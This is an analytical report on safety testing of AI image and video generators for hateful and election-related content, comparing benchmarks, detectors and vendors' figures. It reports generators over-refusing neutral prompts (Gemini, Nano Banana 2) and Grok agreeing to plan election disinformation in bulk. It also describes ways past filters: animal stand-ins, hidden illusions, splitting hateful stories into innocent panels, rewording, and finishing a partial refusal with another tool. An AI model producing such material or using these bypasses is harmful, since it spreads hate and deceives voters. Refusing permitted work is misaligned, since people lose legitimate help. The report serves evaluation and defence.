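In *AnimalFarm*, GPT Image 2 produced hateful images for 66.6% of text prompts, about 185 times the rate OpenAI found for hate. The other third gave no image, so the filters did stop some requests. The bigger difference between the tests is in how the model itself behaved. In OpenAI's test, Images 2.0 made a safe picture for more than four in five hateful prompts, but in *AnimalFarm*'s text-only task, every picture it delivered was hateful. The model apparently tones down ordinary hateful requests but not those in which an animal stands in for the people under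 attack.

Neither figure is a rate for hateful requests in general. OpenAI wrote a broad range of prompts to break its policy, while *AnimalFarm* concentrated on one kind of picture. A narrow test is good at exposing a weakness but gives little evidence of how often users run into it. But a severe weakness in one kind of picture would barely change OpenAI's average if only a few of the 555 prompts were of that kind.

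The table also shows that the models' ranking depends on the denominator. Of the pictures GPT Image 2 delivered, 100.0% were hateful, slightly more than Qwen-Image-2512's 99.3%. But GPT Image 2 withheld a third of the pictures and Qwen-Image-2512 withheld none, so GPT Image 2 delivered hateful pictures for a much smaller share of all queries. That share is the useful figure for someone who wants to know how much hateful material a product gives out.

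Scoring only the images that models return can also mean comparing the models on different prompts. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2's missing images were concentrated in sensitive subjects, with none returned for 44.0% of the prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion. The researchers caution that its average bias score therefore covers a different set of prompts from the other models' scores.

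Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people, which it refused on all three attempts. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a filter has detected hatred, since it may only have been triggered by the mention of an ethnic group. ADL's test had no harmless prompts for comparison, so a tool that refused everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI's Sora 2 test was better designed in this respect because it included harmless videos.

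### Newer video generators

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive of the 2026 video tests. It contains 11,024 harmful requests for generators that make video and sound together, and each request combines at least two of text, images, audio and video. Hate and discrimination is one of five roughly equal categories, alongside violence, sexual content, illegal activities and politically sensitive content. The published totals combine all five, so they don't show the rate for hate alone.

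Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator from ByteDance, produced the intended harmful result for 34.02% of all requests and 31.18% of openly harmful ones. The three open-weight generators did so for 82% to 96% of openly harmful requests.

Seedance 2.0's failure rate ranged from 5.5% to 65.9%, depending on which inputs a request combined. ADL used only text prompts. A product could do well in such a test and still fail most of the time when a user expresses the same idea through several kinds of input.

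Jiang and colleagues also measured the recall of eight existing safety models that check requests before generation. The best caught 71.5% of the harmful requests. The 96.82% that OpenAI reported for Sora 2 measures a different task, because Sora 2's filters could inspect the finished video, while these models had to predict from the inputs whether a harmful video would result.

### Safe, or just bad at drawing?

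A request can get past every filter and still produce nothing hateful if the generator can't make what the user wanted. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video models, therefore reports both a bypass rate, the share of harmful requests that get past the filter, and a harmful generation rate, which measures how often harmful content actually appears. When the researchers rephrased prompts into more complicated situations, the models had trouble producing videos that matched the harmful idea. The researchers attributed this more to limited ability than to better safety.

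The results for Seedance 2.0 and its open-weight competitors fit that explanation. Disguising the aim of a request raised Seedance 2.0's rate of harmful videos from 31% to between 35% and 45%, depending on the type of disguise. For the open-weight generator MiniMax-H3, disguise lowered the rate from 82% to between 53% and 62%. Disguise can help a request get past a filter, but when there is little filtering, it mainly makes the request harder to carry out. The groups of requests also differed in other ways, such as their mix of inputs, so disguise may not account for the whole change.

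If limited ability has been protecting users, some of that protection will disappear as generators improve. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), which tested hateful stories spread over several pictures, hints at this. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2 each completed about 94% or 95% of the 990 stories they attempted, so they refused or failed about equally often. But the newer model was better at getting the hateful story across, with 99.0% of its completed stories being hateful, compared with 82.9% of the older model's. The study used the developer interface and counted whole sequences, so these percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's rates for single images in ChatGPT.

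The same effect makes it harder to compare results over time. A company could strengthen its filters and still see more hateful output in tests, because requests that once produced a muddled picture now produce a clear one. ADL's refusal count would not show that change, because a muddled video counts the same as effective propaganda.

### Who decides that a picture is hateful

Every unsafe-output rate depends on a person or a model judging the output. OpenAI used an automated grader for its image tests. Jiang and colleagues at first planned to have three AI models, from Alibaba, Google and ByteDance, vote on each video. All three agreed on only 62.29% of the outputs, and people who inspected the results found that the models had missed harm that arose from sound and picture together.

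The researchers therefore had three trained experts judge all 32,592 outputs independently, and the experts were unanimous on 96.26% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.933. Agreement was much higher than many people would expect on such a disputed subject, perhaps partly because the experts only had to decide whether a video showed the particular harm that the request aimed at. That is easier than deciding whether an ambiguous cartoon endorses the swastika in it.

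Automated grading works better in some tests than in others. *VMDT* reports agreement scores between people and its AI judge of 0.817 for offensive content and 0.838 for political content. Grading errors matter most when the reported rate is very low. If OpenAI's grader was wrong about six of the 487 hateful prompts it counted as producing a safe image, the number of unsafe images would rise from two to eight, and the rate from 0.36% to 1.4%.

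Some pictures are hard to classify under any of these schemes. For *Re-generating hate*, Crichton and Torres (2026) collected extremist images from Telegram and X, including examples from the 2023 Dublin riots and the 2024 unrest in Southport. They turned the images into text prompts and had commercial image models recreate them. The models often removed the most explicit extremist markers, but the underlying bias frequently survived, sometimes in a different form. If the same happened to the recruiting poster described earlier, it would lose the swastika but keep the adoring crowd, the uniforms and the suggestion of who doesn't belong.

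Crichton and Torres argue that this is no accident, and that far-right imagery suits commercial models because of their built-in biases and visual style. Their experiment supports the finding better than it supports this explanation. Turning a picture into a text prompt discards detail, so an explicit symbol might disappear before the image model receives the request. The ideological slant might survive because the prompt describes it, not because the image model adds it. Comparing each prompt with both the original and the finished picture would help show whether the prompt or the model was responsible.

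ADL's test would count a softened poster of this kind as a missed refusal, because the tool should have declined to make it. OpenAI's grader would probably record the same poster as safe, and so as a success for the model's training.

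## Why do filters miss hateful content that a person recognises?

Some hateful pictures get past filters with nothing left out, unlike the softened recruiting poster, for three reasons. The words that a filter checks may not determine what the picture will mean. The message may lie in the picture's overall pattern, at a scale that the classifier does not analyse. Or the message may appear only when several images or edits are combined, none of which is hateful alone.

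### Ordinary words, hateful pictures

The crudest prompt filter, a list of banned words, works only when the words themselves are hateful. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) reports that users of the forum 4chan made hateful memes in bulk in October 2023 with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and similar tools, and that the images circulating there included Mickey Mouse as a concentration camp guard. A cartoon mouse is harmless and a history teacher may need a picture of a camp, but combining the two is offensive. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* describes a 2026 benchmark, TwoHamsters, that tests image generators on harmful combinations of individually harmless concepts.

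Even a language model that checks the whole text prompt will miss the hateful part if the user supplies it separately as a picture.

### Slurs and symbols hidden in scenery

Filters can miss hateful illusions, which are images of harmless scenes whose overall pattern shows a hate symbol or slur. A viewer might notice only a crowded street up close, but see from across the room that the light and dark areas form a word. In 2023, Cauberghs found such images on 4chan containing Nazi symbols, portraits of Hitler and antisemitic slogans.

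In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters catch hateful messages blended into everyday scenes. They collected 62 messages, made up of 23 slurs and slogans and 39 pictures of hate symbols. Using the open-weight generator Stable Diffusion, they combined each message with 30 scenes to make 1,860 images. The written prompts described only the scenery, and the researchers supplied each message separately as a picture, so a check of the prompts would have found nothing hateful.

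Three members of the research team then looked at every image and judged by majority vote that 1,571 of the 1,860 (84.5%) carried the intended message. The message was visible straight away in 1,031 of those, while in the other 540 they found it only after blurring or shrinking the image. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, which examines finished pictures, blocked 3.0% of all the images.

The annotators had the list of messages and knew to look for them, so 84.5% measures how often the message could be recovered, and casual viewers would presumably notice it less often. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. It used posts in which parts of a scene, such as hair or clothing, formed a word that completed a harmful message. Four people who knew about the hidden words read 95.75% of them. Another 114 people, who had not been told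 about the words, judged about 64% of these posts harmful on desktop computers and 71% on phones. Each of the 114 rated only two posts of this type. A caption with a missing word also encouraged them to search the picture, so viewers might notice the message less often in an illusion posted without a caption.

Qu and colleagues ran six moderation classifiers on the 1,571 hateful illusions and on the 62 original messages in plain view. The table shows the share each classifier flagged.

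| Classifier | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open-source) | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft, image and text | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft, image only | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

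Q16 did best on hidden messages, with detection rates of 20.9% and 24.5%, but it also flagged 17% of a set of harmless illusions that contained digits. It was therefore only slightly more likely to flag a hidden slur than a hidden number, and much of its apparent success may come from a tendency to flag odd-looking pictures.

Even when the messages were not hidden, OpenAI's tool flagged only one of the 23 slurs and one of the 39 symbols, so its failure on illusions is weak evidence that hiding a message defeats filters. The tool had no separate category for hateful images, so OpenAI may not have designed it to look for them, although the researchers counted any unsafe label as a success. Microsoft's image-and-text classifier provides better evidence, because it flagged 17 of the 39 symbols in plain view and almost none of the hidden ones. Neither slurs nor symbols were consistently easier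 to detect. Stable Diffusion's checker was much better at detecting slurs, while Google's classifier and both of Microsoft's were better at detecting symbols.

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text, usually does far better on plain messages than on those hidden in illusions. Google's Gemini 2 flagged 87.0% of the plain slurs and 89.7% of the plain symbols. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged all of them, but its score is not independent evidence, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to remove messages it did not consider hateful. On the illusions, Gemini 2 fell to 3.0% for slurs and 4.3% for symbols, and GPT-4o to 2.3% and 3.2%. Of nine VLMs, the open-weight model LLaVA-Next scored highest, with 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols, when given instructions that led it step by step towards looking for a hidden pattern. It also flagged 9% of the harmless illusions.

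Ignorance of extremist symbols can't explain these scores, because even the best VLM answered correctly only 9.5% of the time when the researchers asked what digit an illusion contained.

### Why the vision encoder loses the pattern

Qu and colleagues trace the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a model that converts an image into numbers for the other parts to use. Q16, Stable Diffusion's checker and several of the VLMs share an encoder called CLIP. Its developers trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their captions. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers, *a*, and a caption into another, *b*, and training pushes up the similarity between lists that belong together:

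similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Captions mostly name the obvious things in a photograph, such as a truck or a brick wall, so an encoder learns to represent those. Pictures whose overall layout carries a second meaning were rare in the training data, and few of their captions would have mentioned that meaning.

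Three observations fit this account. When the researchers plotted CLIP's numbers for the illusions, pictures of the same scene clustered together regardless of which slur they contained. The numbers for the illusions were closer to the numbers for the description of the scene than to the numbers for the message. A map of the areas that CLIP associated with particular words correctly marked the truck and the bricks, but not the symbol that the ruined building formed.

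These observations are only correlations, but later experiments intervened more directly. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMSP* that the important difference is between fine detail, where brightness changes quickly from one pixel to the next, and broad shapes, where it changes slowly. They measured which areas of an image had the most influence on CLIP. When the characters were on a plain background, nearly all of the most influential areas lay on the characters. On a detailed background, only 59.6% did, but this rose to 73.7% as the researchers filtered out more of the fine detail and left the broad shapes alone. Since only the detail had changed, it must have been making CLIP respond less to the characters.

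Li and colleagues retrained the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight VLM, without changing its language model, and the share of scene-formed words it read rose from 0.5% to 89.3%. Retraining only the encoder's early layers worked almost as well. Without retraining, a version with a language model many times larger read just 0.6% of the words, and giving it a few solved examples made no real difference. This is strong evidence that the encoder is the bottleneck, at least for this type of picture. It is weaker evidence that retraining would work on other types, because the training and test pictures came from the same collection.

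### What blurring does

People have the same trouble at first. Tu and colleagues noticed that their participants also started by looking at the background detail, then squinted or moved away from the screen. Software can imitate this by altering the image before a model judges it. Of the many alterations Qu and colleagues tried, the best was to blur the image and then increase the contrast.

An invented example shows why the order makes sense. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the area inside a hidden letter is on average 15 units darker than the area around it. Leaves and bricks make individual pixels vary by about 60 units, which swamps the difference. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. If each average covers 400 pixels that vary independently, the variation shrinks to:

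60 / √400 = 3

The letter is still about 15 units darker than its background, so it now stands out clearly from the remaining variation, but only as faint grey on grey. The contrast step, histogram equalisation, spreads the brightness values over the whole range and makes this faint difference a strong one. In real photographs, the variation shrinks less than in this example because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other.

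With the altered images, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But those figures count only hateful illusions. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tested simple filters on a mixture of the same hateful illusions and the harmless ones with digits, and scored them by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of hateful images caught + share of harmless images passed) / 2

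A detector that flags everything scores 50%. No single filter got above about 60%, because the filters that exposed more of the hidden messages also raised more false alarms. A blur strong enough to reveal a word that fills the picture will also erase a word the size of a road sign. In Tu and colleagues' tests, blurring and contrast enhancement cut one model's accuracy on small, plainly visible characters from 97.1% to 10.0%.

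The better detectors therefore use several versions of each picture. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original along with copies filtered to different degrees, which raised its accuracy on characters in realistic scenes from 3.8% to 77.2%. A single fixed blur with contrast enhancement reached 39.6%. Chen and Soydaner made seven versions of each picture, including blurred, high-contrast and outline views, and compared them with the same versions of every message in a library of known slurs and symbols. Their system learns which versions to rely on for each picture. It caught 95.9% of the hateful illusions and let through 90.6% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 93.2%.

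That is a big improvement, but a false alarm rate of 9.4% would be a serious problem if a platform used the system on every upload. If 100 of a million uploads were hateful illusions, the system would find about 96 of them and wrongly flag about 94,000 other pictures. The real number of false alarms could be much lower, because the harmless test images were all illusions too, and an ordinary photo has no hidden digit to confuse with a symbol. But people also see faces and signs in random patterns, and Cauberghs asks how anyone would tell those from deliberate messages. The system also depends on its library, and its accuracy drops on families of symbols that are new to it.

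*ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the library by training a small network to reconstruct the hidden pattern, which a VLM then reads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 60.2% of hidden shapes this way, compared with 6.3% when it received the picture directly, and the extra step took about seven milliseconds. But the network learns the traces of a particular way of making illusions, so accuracy was under 5% on pictures made with one alternative tool.

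### Do newer models do better?

The VLMs in Qu and colleagues' study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Tu and colleagues tested models on characters hidden in realistic scenes. GPT-5.2 read 3.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro read 5.2%, while people read 99.0%. The characters were ordinary digits, letters and Chinese characters, so reluctance to give an offensive answer does not explain the models' low scores.

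In November 2026, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GestaltBench*, reported results for 11 models on several kinds of picture that make sense only as a whole. On English words hidden in scenes, the three OpenAI models got worse with each release:

| Reader | Hidden words read |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (best model) | 8.4% |
| People | 82.9% |

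All three OpenAI models recognised animals in ordinary photographs about 79% of the time. General progress in understanding images evidently did not carry over to this task. The figure for humans comes from seven people who saw a sample of the pictures, but the gap is far too wide for these limits to matter.

Some current products might not fail. Neither study tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and Pu and colleagues gave each model one attempt without any tools. A model that can run code could blur or shrink a picture for itself, although it would need some reason to suspect a picture that looks like a street. The benefit would also vary. With shrunken images, the VLMs in *SemVink* (2025) recognised 91% to 100% of hidden words and objects, up from at most 5%. When Chen and Soydaner shrank the same set of images for a smaller model, it recognised only 2.7%.

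### Stories with innocent panels

Blurring doesn't help when no single picture contains the message. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* gives an example from a Nazi children's book of 1936. In one illustration, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In another, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each scene is unremarkable on its own, but together they imply that the lawyer swindled the couple and that Jews in general are swindlers.

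In a story told over several panels, a filter could judge every picture correctly and still pass the whole story. When someone instead reaches a forbidden picture through a series of small edits, each request may look minor, but the last picture contains the whole violation, so output blocking still has a chance to catch it.

Chat-based image generators make such stories easy to produce because they keep characters and settings consistent from one picture to the next. To test them, the researchers read 4,151 posts from 4chan's politics board from March 2026 and kept 55 stories, most of them racist. They rewrote each story as two to five requests for ordinary-looking panels. They then tried each story three times in every combination of two languages and three visual styles on five generators from Google and OpenAI, for a total of 4,950 attempts.

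The generators finished 4,717 stories. Depending on the model, between 2.2% and 6.2% of attempts failed, some because of technical faults rather than refusals. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the finished stories hateful. About 87% of all attempts, including the failed ones, produced a hateful story.

The gap between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2, mentioned earlier, comes entirely from the Chinese stories. GPT Image 1.5 conveyed the hateful message in 99.0% of its finished English stories but only 66.1% of the Chinese ones, because it often wrote meaningless characters in the speech bubbles and signs. GPT Image 2 can write legible Chinese, and it conveyed the message in about 99% of its finished stories in both languages.

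The researchers then tried to detect the stories, using 969 hateful sets of pictures and 990 harmless ones with similar characters and settings. A harmless version might replace a racist final remark with a friendly one, so a detector could not succeed just by reacting to Black or Jewish characters.

| Detector | What it receives | Hateful stories caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Finished panels | 7.3% | 1.0% |
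| Q16 | Finished panels | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Finished panels | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Finished panels | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini, describing the story first | Finished panels | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini, during the conversation | First panel and all prompts so far | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini, during the conversation | All prompts so far | 97.3% | 1.8% |

The researchers joined the finished panels of each story into a single image, so even Q16 received the whole story. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small VLM from Google, still missed a third of the hateful stories when it had to give an immediate verdict. Asking it to describe the story first raised the detection rate to 80.2% and nearly eliminated false alarms, presumably because a written description has to include how one panel leads to the next.

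The best results came from checking the conversation before each new panel is generated. The monitor reads the new request together with all the earlier ones and ends the session if they are hateful when combined. It also examines the opening picture if the user supplies one. The same model did poorly on the finished panels, so the improvement comes from the information it receives. Prompts state who the characters are and what they say, which a detector with only pictures has to infer. This approach would not catch a hateful illusion if the monitor read only the text, because the text describes a forest or a street.

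The 97.3% figure comes from a small test of 110 hateful and 110 harmless scripts. The monitor missed three of the hateful scripts and stopped two of the harmless ones, so its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. The scripts were also fixed in advance, so the test did not cover users who reword a story after the monitor stops it. Only the company that runs the generator has access to the conversation. A social network that receives the finished panels has to work from the pictures, and the best method for doing that missed about one hateful story in five.

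## How do generators treat elections, politicians and divisive issues?

The content of a deceptive political picture is usually easy to see, unlike a slur hidden in scenery. A filter can recognise ballots and a drop box, but it also has to determine whether the picture presents an invented event as real. In 2026, before the American midterm elections on 3 November, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how AI products handled false election content. Chatbots rejected false claims about elections stated in words, but every tool that the researchers asked for false images, video or audio produced convincing fakes.

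### The Brennan Center's tests

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the study ran from February to August. Researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and questioned six chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study. Claude, for example, correctly dismissed the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

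The researchers then requested false evidence for the same kinds of claims. The results included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on people registering voters, and a forged government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. Some tools added official seals or real officials without being asked. Norden told Hendrix that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, so no tool's safeguards were complete. But that description isn't a failure rate and can't be compared with the percentages in OpenAI's system cards.

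Most of the chatbots refused to help plan such fakes in bulk. Grok agreed, and in one run its response said that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. SpaceXSI's policy has no clause on elections, so Grok's agreement seems to result more from a missing rule than from a filter error.

In October, the researchers repeated their image tests on six generators. The results were more mixed than the title of Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, suggests. One company had improved significantly, two had made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the others had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

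| Product | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes of election fraud | Consistently made cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on images | Made more realistic images with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

Meta AI's reversal is weak evidence that Meta changed its policy, because it concerns a single document and generators can respond differently to the same request on different days. ChatGPT's change is better established because OpenAI announced it. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT now produces stylised illustrations when a request depicts election interference or might discourage people from voting.

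A cartoon of ballot stuffing can still spread the idea that an election was stolen, but few people would mistake it for a photograph of the crime. Turning the picture into a cartoon therefore removes its value as evidence while leaving room for comment, which OpenAI gives as its aim. This works only if the system recognises the scene as election interference. It also doesn't cover political deception unrelated to voting, such as a realistic picture of a candidate at a party that never happened.

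### When a refusal leaves most of the picture

Many of the refusals in the Brennan Center's tests were partial. The tool made most of the requested scene but quietly left out the detail that made it incriminating. When the researchers asked Runway, a company known for its video generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the tool drew the scene with ordinary mail. The researchers then used Gemini to add the ballots.

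A partial refusal works only if the user stops there. The image already has the lighting, the setting and the suspicious behaviour, so a second company's tool may only have to add a small missing detail. That tool doesn't receive the original request, and checking the edit or the finished image won't help if that company doesn't prohibit such scenes.

The same weakness appeared inside ChatGPT. In the first round, its slower mode would produce a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark identifying it as fictional, and wouldn't remove the mark. The faster mode removed it on request. By October, OpenAI had fixed this. The faster mode drew a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused altogether. Ahmed argues that companies should enforce the same rules in every mode and that an outright refusal is sometimes better than a substitute.

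That argument is convincing for forged documents, where removing one label produces the forgery. It is weaker for illustrations, because someone illustrating an article about mail theft might be happy with the substitute. Safety scores may not reflect this difference, since OpenAI's test for Images 2.5 counts a harmless substitute as a safe image and doesn't measure how easily someone could turn it into the forbidden one.

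### One unsafe image in 282, or eight in ten?

OpenAI warned in the system card for Images 2.5 that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could make political deepfakes more convincing. In the company's own test, very few got past the safeguards.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
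| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

OpenAI did not publish the number of political prompts, but 282 is the smallest number that fits all nine percentages. With 282 prompts, the three models would have shown one, two and three unsafe images. These differences are too small to rank the models, and one failure in 282 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 2%.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, got a very different result in an outside test in late October. Its *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator made images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The generator was presumably Images 2.5, since its successor came out in November.

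The gap between 0.35% and 80% is too large to be random variation. It may be partly because OpenAI and NewsGuard count different things. OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, so a realistic but invented scene with a candidate might pass as satire. NewsGuard counts pictures that would support a false claim. The prompts also differ, as NewsGuard concentrated on candidates, while OpenAI's political category may cover much more. NewsGuard's figure is more useful for judging whether ChatGPT would make an embarrassing fake of a particular candidate, because that is closer to what NewsGuard tested.

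### Who may appear in a political picture?

A year earlier, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had run a simpler test. It asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). The table gives the results for five of the generators.

| Product | Result in the Tow Center's test, October 2025 |
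|---|---|
| Grok | Allowed all fifteen |
| Meta AI | Declined only Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT | Allowed about half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris |
| Gemini | Formerly among the strictest; after an October update, allowed Donald Trump, Joe Biden and others |
| Sora app | Showed nobody who had not opted in |

Attending a protest is legal and seldom embarrassing, so the test measured whether a product would depict public figures at all, not whether it would help deceive voters. Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests to depict Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither produced an accurate likeness.

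OpenAI let public figures opt out of being depicted in ChatGPT's images by submitting a form, but in Sora they had to opt in. The company told CJR that realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness and deception. That is a sensible reason to treat video more strictly, although the detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release. The opt-out protects only politicians who know about the form and use it.

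By 2026, the election rules were about as uneven as the results. OpenAI announced its plan for the year in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). Besides banning campaign messages at scale, it refuses to carry political advertising. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared the companies in June:

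- Google's election page covered deceptive advertising and YouTube videos but did not discuss how the company would prevent its own generators from making deceptive material.
- Meta's statement covered labels for AI-generated content but gave no information about safeguards in Meta AI.
- Microsoft had apparently not updated its commitments from the previous election.
- xAI had no clear election policy.

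Google and Meta were also the two companies whose products became more permissive in the Brennan Center's October test. This may be a coincidence, but an outsider who sees Meta AI produce a fake executive order has no published rule to judge it by.

### What the 2024 tests found

Companies were stricter about politicians in 2024, but their filters had much the same trouble blocking scenes of election fraud. For *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 requests on each of four image generators. Half were for images of Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and half were for images of election fraud or voter intimidation. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

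| Tool | Voting scenes, failures out of 20 | Candidates, failures out of 20 | All failures, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 | 13 | 26 (65%) |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 15 | 0 | 15 (38%) |
| DreamStudio | 8 | 6 | 14 (35%) |
| ChatGPT Plus | 11 | 0 | 11 (28%) |
| All four | 47 of 80 (59%) | 19 of 80 (24%) | 66 of 160 (41%) |

Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus blocked every picture of a candidate but let through more than half of the voting scenes. A prompt about a candidate usually contains a famous name or an obvious description, which are specific details that a filter can detect. A picture of discarded ballots needs no famous person, and it may become a lie only when someone adds a caption saying where and when it happened.

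To get the 41% figure, the researchers counted a failure if either a plain request or a reworded one produced a realistic and misleading picture, so 41% isn't the failure rate for a single attempt. ChatGPT Plus produced nothing realistic in the first round, and all 11 of its failures came after rewording. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but did better than Midjourney because many of DreamStudio's pictures contained obvious errors. As with the video models that drew poorly, this protection disappears when the generator improves.

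Before that year's European elections, Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reported that two of the largest providers were not following safeguards they had recently announced. In an earlier NewsGuard test using 20 prompts based on false news stories, Grok produced usable fakes for 16, Midjourney for nine and OpenAI's DALL·E for two.

All these tests took place at one point in time, whereas *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) repeated the same requests every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November. The researchers turned each of 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into two differently worded image prompts and sent all 400 prompts to three services. Over the whole period, OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 14.8%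 and StarryAI blocked none.

OpenAI and Stability AI had similar average block rates, but their rates followed very different patterns over time. OpenAI blocked between 15% and 20% of the prompts in most weeks. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, two weeks before the election, when it went from blocking about three of the 400 prompts to about 256, or 64%. For people on the presidential tickets, the rate reached 96%. The stricter filtering ended two weeks after the vote, and the researchers found no announced change of policy. Testing Stability AI in mid-October would therefore have given a wrong picture of its filtering on election day.

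Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Across the three services, only three prompts were blocked every week for all 18 weeks. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a request, it blocked the other wording only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI. OpenAI's system also rewrote the requests it accepted, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. For example, it changed a request for a picture of Tim Walz to one for an unnamed male politician. The 17% blocking rate therefore greatly understates how well OpenAI prevented pictures of real politicians.

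But some of the blocks stopped legitimate illustrations rather than deception, because the prompts came from ordinary headlines, including reports of rallies and speeches. OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election. That figure indicates heavy demand, but it likewise doesn't separate deceptive requests from legitimate ones.

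### Gemini's ahistorical soldiers

Efforts to make a generator fairer can also produce false pictures. Google let its Gemini chatbot generate images of people at the start of February 2024 and withdrew the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn Black Vikings and Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, and had apparently refused to draw white people. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

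In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologised for images that were inaccurate or even offensive. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious and refused prompts that weren't offensive.

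The correction had a reasonable purpose. A request for a picture of a doctor doesn't specify the doctor's race, and a generator that always draws a white man repeats a stereotype. But when someone asks for a German soldier in 1943, the date and the army narrow down who could plausibly appear. Applying the correction there misrepresents a regime that built its laws on racial exclusion, which is a particular problem for a history teacher who wants the picture for a lesson.

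Google denied that it had meant Gemini to refuse to generate pictures of any group. The company's intent can't be determined from the images, because a deliberate political choice and a correction applied too broadly could produce the same image of a soldier. But the images do show that a rule can have politically contentious effects even if it doesn't mention politics.

### Should a generator refuse political pictures?

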